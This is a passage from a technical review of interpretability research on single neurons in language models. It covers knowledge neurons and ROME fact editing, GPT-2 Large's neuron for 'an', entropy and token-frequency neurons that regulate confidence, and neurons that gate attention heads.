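A more practical objection is that changing these neurons often fails to change the answer. Silencing the number neurons changed BERT's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results count against the claim that a fact is stored in these neurons alone, but the neurons could still hold a small part of it, like the neuron that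 supplies a fiftieth of the evidence for "2001".

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, argued that facts are stored in whole MLP blocks rather than in a few neurons. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored some of the original internal vectors to see which ones brought the answer back, a method they call causal tracing. Restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token.

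Their editing method, ROME, treats a block's output weights as one memory for the whole layer. The key is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name, and ROME changes the output weights so that this pattern produces a new answer. In the notation used earlier, each neuron's output vector changes as

new vᵢ = vᵢ + mᵢd

where the direction d is the same for every neuron in the layer and the amount mᵢ differs between neurons. A successful edit of this kind says little about what any single neuron stores.

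Meng and colleagues compared ROME with a version of Dai's editing method on 7,500 false statements. They counted how often an edit made the false answer more probable than the true one, and how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | False answer ahead | Same, with prompt reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
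| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing a few knowledge neurons thus had little effect. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings, but Niu and colleagues found that they often failed when the fact itself took another form. After ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" and a dentist for "tooth pain".

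The failure on reversed facts is weak evidence against storage. Editing a memory that uses the country as its key would not change the response to the city, and Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in only one direction. Unedited models have a similar limitation. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" failed to infer the reverse. The failure on synonyms is more serious, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" should lead to the same stored fact if the memory is organised by meaning.

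In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether a successful edit shows that a fact was stored where the edit was made. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal-tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME edited the fact at that layer. If editing works by overwriting what a layer stores, it should work best in layers with large tracing effects.

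Tracing effects did not predict where editing would work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, their correlation with editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer by itself explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's score averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening the fact. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

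They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in other layers. If so, finding where a representation carries a fact is a different problem from finding the best place to change the answer. Their experiments compare whole layers and don't test Dai's neurons directly, but they list Dai's study among those that use interventions to confirm a location, and the same caution applies to it.

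### From influence to storage

A neuron can influence an answer without storing anything specific to it. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of all capital cities equally whenever the missing word should be a capital. Switching it off makes "Dublin" less probable in a sentence about Ireland and "Paris" less probable in a sentence about France, because the logits of capitals fall relative to those of other words. Since the neuron affects all capitals equally, it contains nothing that distinguishes one answer from the other.

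Dai's filter wouldn't remove this neuron, since every rewording of the Irish question still asks for a capital. The overlap of 1.23 neurons between facts with the same relation suggests that the filter let some such neurons through. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies neurons of this general type by contrasting prompts about one relation with prompts about others. Deactivating them makes the model's answers worse for new subjects with the same relation, and the effects extend to other languages.

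In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to exclude neurons with such general effects by keeping only those shared by fewer than 10% of a relation's facts. They then edited these neurons' output weights by subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became BERT's first choice for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons fire fairly selectively, but weaker evidence about what they originally wrote, because adding a large multiple of a new word's embedding could work with any neuron that fires on the sentence. Editing random neurons may have failed simply because most of them were nearly inactive.

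A better test of storage is activation patching between two questions of the same kind. If the activation carries information about Ireland in particular, replacing it with the value from a question about France's capital should disturb the answer. If it only reflects that the question is about a capital, the swap should make no difference.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports this test for 12 neurons that influence a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of removing each possible subset of the 12 ranked almost identically on the original and reworded questions, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. By the standards of Dai's experiments, these neurons look like good candidates for storing the facts.

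Replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, however, left the answers almost unchanged. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5, so they can't determine which capital the model chooses. On ten new questions, setting the same neurons to zero still reduced the lead by 24%, as one would expect if they support answering this type of question in general. The test covers only 20 questions in one format, and the researchers selected these neurons differently from Dai and colleagues, so it doesn't establish that BERT's knowledge neurons would behave the same way. But it clearly shows that neurons can have a strong and stable influence on answers without storing the facts themselves. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a related reason for caution. It replicated Dai's method in GPT-2's last layer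 and found that much the same neurons were selected for different facts, and that zeroing the selected neurons made the right answer more probable.

Researchers still infer that neurons store facts from the neurons' influence on a model's answers. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) zeroed the 1% of neurons that mattered most for a category of facts in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on related questions fell by more than 90%, compared with 8% to 9% when they zeroed random neurons. They concluded that the models store similar knowledge in similar components. The comparison with random neurons can't establish this, because zeroing neurons that the models need for any question in the category would produce the same result, whether or not they store the facts.

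### Neurons for one person or place

The best reply for the storage view comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven models for entity cells, neurons that respond consistently to varied prompts about the same entity, such as a person or a place, and found them mainly in the early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity's cell stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but left its recall of facts about other entities intact.

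For most entities, switching on one neuron was also enough for the model to give correct facts about the entity, even when the prompt didn't mention it. The same neurons responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages. A neuron that supports every capital question equally couldn't produce these results, because switching it on wouldn't specify the country. The results also differ from those for GPT-2 XL described earlier, where patching any one neuron never changed an answer as intended.

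However, an entity cell seems to hold an entity's identity rather than the facts about it. If one early neuron gives the model access to a person's birthplace, profession and spouse, it probably works as an index that later components use to look these up. Its effect on the answer would then be mostly indirect. This is a different form of storage from holding a fact in the neuron itself, such as the link between Ireland and Dublin. The results also come from a curated set of entities, and Yona and colleagues found that the causal evidence varied between model families and was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B.

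### Whether the neurons depend on the question

Dai's method keeps only the neurons that recur across rewordings, so it can't show how much the neurons supporting a fact change with the wording. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) finds facts that no fixed set of neurons accounts for. It proposes that for these facts the neurons correspond to the query, and that the attention blocks, which Dai's experiments left out, help determine which neurons the model uses.

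Changing the task has a similar effect. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* compares tasks that apply different operations to the same fact and finds that different parameters support the fact in each task. This is a harder test than rewording, because rewording a question about Ireland's capital leaves the task unchanged. A neuron could pass every test in ParaRel and still not be involved when the model uses the same fact in another task. Dai and colleagues left open whether BERT can use its stored facts more generally, for example in reasoning.

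Single neurons may also be too small a unit. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that a fact may be spread over many neurons that each contribute little, which would explain why editing a few has limited effects. It recommends sparse autoencoder features instead, and reports that editing features erases private information more successfully than editing neurons and generalises better to reworded questions. These results support a more spread-out form of storage, but better erasure alone doesn't show where the model stored the information, for the reasons Hase and colleagues give.

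These results make it unlikely that the same few neurons store a given fact for every wording and task. Individual neurons could still have narrower roles. Some might identify Ireland and others might make the names of capitals more likely as outputs, with the link to Dublin spread across many more. Dai's neurons could belong to any of these groups. Swapping their activations between facts with the same relation would help determine which, but Dai and colleagues only set the activations to zero or doubled them.

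## The GPT-2 Large neuron that predicts “an”

The choice between "a" and "an" is easier to trace than the recall of a fact, because there are only two candidates and a simple rule separates them. But the right article depends on the first sound of the next word, which a language model has not yet produced when it picks the article. In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for the components behind this choice in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers. They did the work in a 48-hour hackathon and entered it as *We Discovered An Neuron*. The neuron they found acts directly on the logit for "an" by adding something close to that token's own vector to the residual stream.

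### From a pair of prompts to one neuron

GPT-2 seldom ranks "an" first. Miller and Neo gave up on GPT-2 Small, and even for GPT-2 Large they needed a rather contrived prompt: "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it tended to predict other continuations, such as "up". When they replaced "apple" with "lemon" for comparison, the model gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

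They first used the "logit lens" on the apple run, computing logits from the residual stream after each layer as though that layer were the last. Over roughly the first 30 layers, the stream moved towards "a". The MLP block in layer 31 (counting from zero) then moved it sharply towards "an".

Next they patched whole blocks, copying the output of one block at a time from the apple run into the lemon run. If D is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the result of a patch is

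recovery = (D after patching − D for lemon) / (D for apple − D for lemon)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference between the prompts. The attention block in layer 26 had a marked effect. Miller and Neo took this as the point where information about the fruit reaches the word "picked", from which the model predicts the article. The MLP blocks in layers 0 and 31 also stood out. The first MLP block in GPT-2 seems to act as an extension of the embedding, so it probably mattered only because it processes the one word that differs between the prompts.

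The neurons in a block all receive the same input and don't affect one another, so Miller and Neo could patch the neurons of layer 31 one by one. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, compared with 49% for patching the whole block.

One neuron can recover about as much as its whole block if the other neurons' effects nearly cancel. Suppose D is 2 for the apple prompt and −2 for the lemon prompt, a difference of 4 to recover. Neuron 892 adds 2, or 50%. If some of the other 5,119 neurons add 1 in total and the rest subtract 1.04, the block adds 1.96, or 49%. So the other neurons may be quite active even though their net effect is close to zero. The sum is only approximate in the real model, because later layers and the final normalisation respond to the block's combined output. A recovery of 50% is also not half of a fixed total, since two more neurons could recover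 30% each if others took 60% away.

### How much of the effect is direct

A reader of Miller and Neo's write-up noticed that layer 31 seemed to add about 1.5 to the logit difference under the logit lens, while neuron 892 seemed to add only about 0.4 in the patching results. The reader asked what accounted for the other 1.1. Miller and Neo answered that the two plots use different units. The first is in logits, and the second is a fraction of the difference between the prompts. This explains the apparent mismatch, but not how much of the 1.5 logits comes from the neuron. One could calculate that by applying the direct-effect formula to “an” and “a” and taking the difference.

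Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped judge the hackathon, asked in his feedback on *We Discovered An Neuron* how much the neuron contributes to the logits directly and how much through later layers. Four layers follow layer 31, so part of the 50% could be indirect.

Patching layer 31 recovers only half of the difference, which is also odd because the logit lens suggests that this layer makes the whole switch to "an". Miller and Neo suggested that a later MLP block might strengthen "a" on the lemon prompt, whether or not layer 31 has been patched. The results may also differ because the logit lens compares the stream before and after a layer within a single run, whereas patching compares two runs. If layer 31 also pushes somewhat towards "an" on the lemon prompt, the logit lens includes that push in the layer's effect, but patching leaves it out because it is present in both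 runs.

Nanda thought the patching was the most convincing part of the project and the rest weaker. He objected to one test in which Miller and Neo flipped the sign of the neuron's activation and called this ablation. GeLU never returns a large negative number, so the model could not have produced the flipped value, and any damage it does is hard to interpret.

Patching shows only that the neuron matters on this particular prompt, as Miller and Neo acknowledged when another reader asked how they had chosen the task. They also said that "a" and "an" were the first pair they tried, so they had not picked the neatest result from a long list. For evidence beyond the prompt, they examined the neuron's weights and a large sample of text.

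### The weights and the text sample

Neuron 892's output weights have a far higher dot product with the vector for "an" than with the vectors for ordinary tokens such as "any" and "had". GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so this is also the dot product in the direct-effect formula. It is the highest for "an" across all neurons in the model and the highest for this neuron across all tokens. The tokens with the next-highest dot products are mostly variants of "an", such as "An".

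Miller and Neo then ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They grouped the positions by the neuron's activation and measured the share of each group where "an" was the model's top prediction. This share rose somewhat noisily with the activation until it reached 100%.

This is good evidence that the model tends to predict "an" when neuron 892 is strongly active, across many kinds of text, and the neuron's output weights help explain why. But it doesn't show that the neuron is active whenever the model predicts "an". Several other neurons have fairly high dot products with the token and could promote it in other contexts. The sample also contains few predictions of "an", since the model ranked the word first only about 1,500 times, although it occurred about 12,000 times.

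A neuron's output weights can match a token closely without its activation reliably predicting that token. When Miller and Neo searched for other tokens that one neuron matched much better than the rest, they found neuron 1921 in layer 28 for "though". Its activation predicted "though" much less reliably than the "an" neuron's predicted "an", partly because the neuron also promotes "however". They then required that the neuron be the best match for the token and the token the best match for the neuron, each by a wide margin. In the five top-scoring pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token.

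### Which attention heads activate these neurons

Neo later studied what activates such neurons. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) call them next-token neurons, meaning neurons whose output weights closely match the embedding of some token. They selected the 40 neurons with the closest matches in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, kept the 20 that activated it most, and cut words from the beginning of each prompt as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. This shortened a news article about a baseball team to a few words ending in "stadiums can come and", which activate the neuron for "go".

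To find the heads responsible, they used the dot product

attribution of head h to neuron i = (output of head h) · kᵢ

where kᵢ is the neuron's input weights. This is the head's own contribution to the neuron's input, leaving normalisation aside. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its attribution was more than two standard deviations above the average. The measure leaves out anything a head does through components in between, which takes other methods, such as tracing gradients over several steps.

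The interesting heads are active on only some of a neuron's top prompts. One head contributes to the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the "number" neuron, which is in layer 31 like the "an" neuron, one head contributes in rankings ("peaked at number one") and another in identifiers ("mobile number", "passport number"). In GPT-2 Medium, one head activates a "day" neuron after "one" in sentences about the future, and another activates it in "modern-day".

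In these cases the heads distinguish the contexts and the neuron merges them, since it writes the same vector for a ranking as for a telephone number. (Influence can run in the opposite direction too, since some neurons control later heads.)

Neo and colleagues chose these examples from heads that were easy to explain, and their broader test gave weaker results. For each head that was active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's top prompts, they had GPT-4 describe how the active prompts differed from the others. GPT-4 then used only that description to guess which of ten new prompts the head would be active on. The score averages GPT-4's accuracy on its "active" guesses and its accuracy on its "inactive" guesses, so random guessing should score about 0.5.

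| Neurons tested | Mean score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, next-token neurons | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium, next-token neurons | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Large, next-token neurons | 0.575 |
| GPT-2 Large, random neurons in the last five layers | 0.558 |
| Pythia 160M, next-token neurons | 0.621 |
| Pythia 1.4B, next-token neurons | 0.574 |

Heads that favour particular contexts also appear outside GPT-2, in the separate Pythia family of open models. But in GPT-2 Large, the only model with a control group, next-token neurons scored just 0.017 above random ones. The difference between the two score distributions is statistically significant, but the typical head is hardly easier to describe when it feeds a next-token neuron. The higher scores in the smaller models are difficult to interpret without random neurons from those models. Some scores were low because GPT-4 did not identify heads that respond to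 any repeated phrase and described them vaguely instead.

Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero in the three GPT-2 models. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts. The falls were small relative to the original probabilities, perhaps because similar heads made up for the missing one. The experiment confirms that the head helps predict the token, but path ablation would be needed to show that it does so through the neuron.

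Scoring heads one at a time can miss neurons that several heads activate together. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) addresses this in GPT-2 Small by adding the effects of several heads whose behaviour is stable across texts. It finds first-layer neurons that respond to general properties of the preceding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

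### Where the choice of "an" comes from

Neuron 892 acts at the word "picked", so attention must have brought the information about the apple there. The neuron could still determine the article by converting a signal that "apple" is coming into a prediction of "an". Or an earlier component may have already done that, and the neuron strengthens the result.

Miller and Neo found some evidence for the second possibility when they compared the residual stream with the neuron's input weights layer by layer. The match began to grow around layer 16, and no single layer was responsible for most of it. The input weights also have a high dot product with the vector for "an", though lower than that of the output weights. Miller and Neo therefore described it as at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which responds to a signal for "an" already in the stream and adds to it.

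Newer models provide clearer evidence that the noun is chosen before the article. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right because the next word should be "accountant". They studied transcoder features instead of neurons, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into later features for saying "a" or "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Both effects became much weaker with all the other features held fixed, so the noun features act largely through the later ones.

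In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In late layers, a linear map from the internal state just before the article included the word after the article in its top five guesses about 90% of the time, although they tested only cases where the model's own top predictions were right. They also found a direction in the embeddings that separates words by first sound rather than first letter, grouping "hour" with "apple" and "university" with "banana". Changing the state along the corresponding direction before the article switched the choice between "a" and "an" in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. They did not identify the heads or neurons that perform the computation.

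These findings may not carry over to GPT-2 Large. The Qwen-3 models closest to it in size always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's task and seldom had any noun features active. But Hanna and Ameisen's prompts required the model to infer the noun, whereas Miller and Neo's prompt contains the word "apple" and a pattern that makes repeating it likely. Copying a fruit from a few words back is much easier than inferring "accountant", and the effect of attention in layer 26 is consistent with copying.

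Neuron 892 most likely mainly carries out a choice that earlier layers have prepared. It still influences the outcome, because "a" was ahead on the apple prompt until layer 31, and the model predicts "an" only if it overtakes "a". The neuron is a good example of a key-value memory whose value is a single token. One could test whether the choice is made earlier by patching the attention output of layer 26 from the apple run into the lemon run while holding neuron 892 at its lemon value. If "an" still made most of the gain on "a" that it makes when the neuron is free to change, the neuron would be one of several routes by which the earlier choice reaches the output. If "an" gained little, most of the signal from layer 26 would have to pass through this neuron.

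## The GPT-2 Small neuron that changes confidence without favouring a word

Neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, has large output weights, but unlike those of the "an" neuron, they don't closely match any one token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that when this neuron fires strongly, the model spreads its probability over more tokens, usually without changing which token is most likely. They measured this spread with entropy, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. Gurnee and colleagues, who had noticed such neurons while comparing GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, named them entropy neurons.

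### Writing where the unembedding hardly reads

Since only differences between logits matter, a neuron's direct effect depends on how much its dot products differ between tokens. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with

logit variance of neuron i = variance over all tokens t of (vᵢ · uₜ) / (|vᵢ| |uₜ|)

where the vertical bars stand for a vector's length. They then looked in the last layer for neurons with a low logit variance and unusually large output weights. The combination is odd because training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so large weights that did nothing should have shrunk. They chose six such neurons in GPT-2 Small, including 2378.

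To find out where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which turns the 768 coordinates of the residual stream into 50,257 logits. The method finds perpendicular directions in the stream and ranks them by how strongly they affect the logits. The last dozen or so directions have almost no direct effect on any logit, and the six neurons write almost exclusively to this "effective null space".

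Vocabulary projection would still rank tokens for neuron 2378, and a reader might find a theme in the ranking, even though the differences in score between tokens are tiny.

### From a larger stream to smaller logits

When neuron 2378 fires, it adds a long vector to the stream in these neglected directions. The dot products x · uₜ hardly change, but x becomes larger, which increases s, the number that the final normalisation divides by. Since each logit is (x · uₜ) / s, all the logits shrink by the same factor.

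Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2. The first has a probability of 0.88. If the neuron doubles s, the logits become 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 0.73. The neuron has favoured neither token, but it has halved the gap between their logits. The entropy rises from 0.53 bits to 0.84, where 1 bit would mean an even split.

A neuron must add a long vector to raise s much. If the stream has length L (after subtracting the mean) and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length w, s grows by a factor of √(1 + (w/L)²). A vector a tenth as long as the stream raises s by only 0.5%, and doubling s requires a vector about 1.7 times as long as the stream. This may be why entropy neurons have such large output weights.

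A neuron can also make the model more confident by shrinking the stream. If the stream already has a component in the null space, the neuron can do this by writing in the opposite direction. Some of the six neurons may work this way, since clipping neurons 584 and 2123 slightly raised the entropy in one experiment.

The ranking of tokens can still change a little. The null space is only approximate, and GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector after the division, so the vector's contribution to each logit doesn't shrink.

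### Separating the two routes

No later block reads what a last-layer neuron writes. Its output can therefore reach the logits in only two ways, through its own dot products with the unembedding vectors or through s. Stolfo and colleagues separated the two by mean-ablating a neuron and measuring the change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They did this once with s free to change and once with s frozen at its original value, and took the average size of the change in each case. Then

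share through normalisation = 1 − (change in loss with s frozen) / (total change in loss)

On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing s made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases only a small fraction remained. (The "share" is a loose one. If the two routes push the loss in opposite directions, freezing s can make the effect larger and the share negative.)

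In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalisation, with s replaced by a constant everywhere. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Part of this difference is due to the fine-tuning, which also considerably weakened the neurons' effect in a comparison model that kept its normalisation.

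The modified GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling the neurons explains only part of this overconfidence. Overall prediction got only slightly worse, so the neurons' contribution to GPT-2's average performance is either small or replaceable.

Stolfo and colleagues found that normalisation accounts for roughly 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect remains when s is frozen.

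One possible cause is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had about ten directions to which the logits responded much more weakly, which would give entropy neurons more directions to write to. The comparison covered the unembedding but not the neurons, so the link between dropout and stronger entropy neurons remains a hypothesis.

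### When lower confidence helps

Lower confidence raises the loss a little when the model is right and reduces it by more when the model is wrong. In the two-token example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 if the first token is correct and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.31 if the second is correct. Halving the logits therefore reduces the average loss if the second token is correct more than about 19% of the time.

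Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 2378 on real text by clipping it, which means resetting its activation to the average whenever it rose above the average. The loss fell slightly where GPT-2 had predicted the right token, but rose where it had confidently predicted a wrong one. In one example, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limits the loss. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, neuron 3228 in layer 31, had the same effects and clearly lowered the entropy.

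The neuron has a more specific role in repeated text, where it limits the model's confidence. GPT-2 has induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. They make the model very confident when a passage appears twice. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and, during the repeat, clipped neuron 2378's activation to its average from the first pass. Entropy fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more confident. For phrases that repeated naturally in web text, entropy fell by up to 20%.

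To find out what makes the neuron fire in repeated text, they forced one induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches it off. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repeats, the activation was about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to whether text is repeating, and much less to which token should come next.

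The head's influence is mostly indirect. For entropy neurons that become more active during repeats, the dot product of an induction head's output with the neuron's input weights is often negative, so the head would directly lower the activation. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 and a head in layer 11 have a strong direct effect and probably pass the information on. The dot-product method that Neo and colleagues used to match heads to next-token neurons would give the wrong sign here.

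An entropy neuron can have a recognisable key, such as repetition, but it has no value, meaning a token or theme that it promotes. It is closer to a gate, because it scales the effect of everything else in the stream on the logits. But it scales everything equally, so it doesn't route information.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

The same study describes a second kind of neuron that regulates confidence, and this kind acts on the logits directly. A token-frequency neuron changes each token's logit roughly in proportion to

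log pₜ − average of log p over the vocabulary

where pₜ is how often token t occurs in the training text. Depending on the sign, the neuron raises common tokens and lowers rare ones or does the opposite. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to look more like these overall frequencies, so moving towards or away from them is another way to adjust confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, by replacing each last-layer neuron's activation with its average while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. If holding the logits fixed sharply reduced the change in loss, the neuron worked mainly through frequency. One such neuron, number 417 in layer 23, brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies and raises the entropy by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model predicts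 common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants.

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) extended this work to what they call rare token neurons. They set last-layer neurons in Pythia models to their average activation and measured the change in loss on uncommon English words. In Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the neurons had a far larger influence than the rest. That measure by itself doesn't show specialisation, because an entropy neuron that changes the loss on all kinds of token could also score highly on rare ones.

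### Whether neuron contributions simply add up

Entropy neurons are a counterexample to a claim that Yang and colleagues present as a theorem in their work on knowledge editing. The claim is that each neuron's contribution to a logit is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons. Their proof omits the division by s from the direct-effect formula, although both models they study, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, normalise the final stream.

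In the two-token example, suppose x · uₜ starts at 2 for both A and B. A "word neuron" adds 2 to the value for A, and we assume for simplicity that it doesn't affect s. An entropy neuron doubles s.

| Active neurons | s | A's logit | B's logit | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Word neuron | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Entropy neuron | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

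The word neuron adds 2 to A's logit when the entropy neuron is off and 1 when the entropy neuron is on. The entropy neuron contributes zero to both logits under the theorem's formula, but turning it on lowers A's probability from 0.88 to 0.73.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Each logit splits exactly into separate terms once s is fixed at its value for a given run. But this split doesn't predict what happens when a neuron changes. Even without normalisation, neurons have indirect effects through later layers. Yang and colleagues' own experiments depend on these effects. They report that zeroing 100 neurons in each of two middle layers of GPT-J sharply reduced the number of important neurons active in the layers that followed.

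The error from freezing s can be large for ordinary components too. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the usual frozen-s estimate of the head's effect with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing s. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In the model without normalisation, they agreed exactly. The error is probably much smaller for a typical MLP neuron, since freezing s made little difference for the 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small.

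However, when Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on the residual stream with 480 prompts, its estimates had about the same errors with and without normalisation. Other nonlinear steps in the model must cause most of these errors.

### Entropy neurons in newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in the last layers of GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They selected neurons with low logit variance and a large share of their output in the null space, and found some in every model. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so a search that requires large weights could miss them.

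They concluded that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. They tested this with false statements, each repeated without its last word, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model answered with the copied word, the answer it had learned in training or something else. Setting all the selected neurons to their average values changed the type of answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases, though this was more than most random sets of neurons did.

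The direction of the changes also only partly supports the conclusion. In every model except Mistral, answers that had been neither copied nor learned changed to the copied answer more often than with random neurons. But in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, learned answers changed to the copied answer less often than with random neurons.

The test is also poorly suited to these neurons. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token, which stays the same when all the logits are divided by the same number, so any changed answers must come mostly from the neurons' small direct effects. Measuring the probability of the copied word would have been a better way to detect a change in confidence.

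Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found that the two sets largely overlapped, with very similar weight sizes and logit variances. Further training therefore probably didn't change the neurons' output weights much, but it could still have changed how strongly they fire.

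## Neurons that switch attention heads and other neurons

An entropy neuron scales the effect of everything in the stream at once. A neuron that scaled the output of just one attention head would be more selective. It would determine whether the information that head carries reaches the current token, which is routing in the strict sense. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that seem to do this. Their main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4, which acts on head 0 in layer 5.

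### How a head switches off

A head can't attend to nothing, because its attention weights must sum to one. When no token is relevant, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Gurnee and colleagues put the same start marker before every text they ran through GPT-2 Medium. No token precedes the marker, so what a head copies from it is always the same and carries no information about the text. For the median head, the copied vector is also 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

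If we treat that vector as zero and write A₀ for the attention on the first token, then

head output ≈ (1 − A₀) × (weighted average of what the head reads from the other tokens)

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls 1 − A₀ an implicit gate on the head, where A₀ is the head's attention weight on the first token. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.2 to the first token, 0.6 to "apple" and 0.2 to "tree". Adding 2.8 to the first token's pre-softmax score changes the weights to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. "Apple" still gets three times as much attention as "tree", but the head's output is a quarter as long.

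Experiments on Mistral 7B support the idea that this is an off state. In the layers that *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head.

The softmax seems to make a sink necessary. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model should act at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that a one-layer softmax attention model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token wherever there is no trigger. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink, because its attention weights don't have to sum to one.

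### How a neuron can turn a head down

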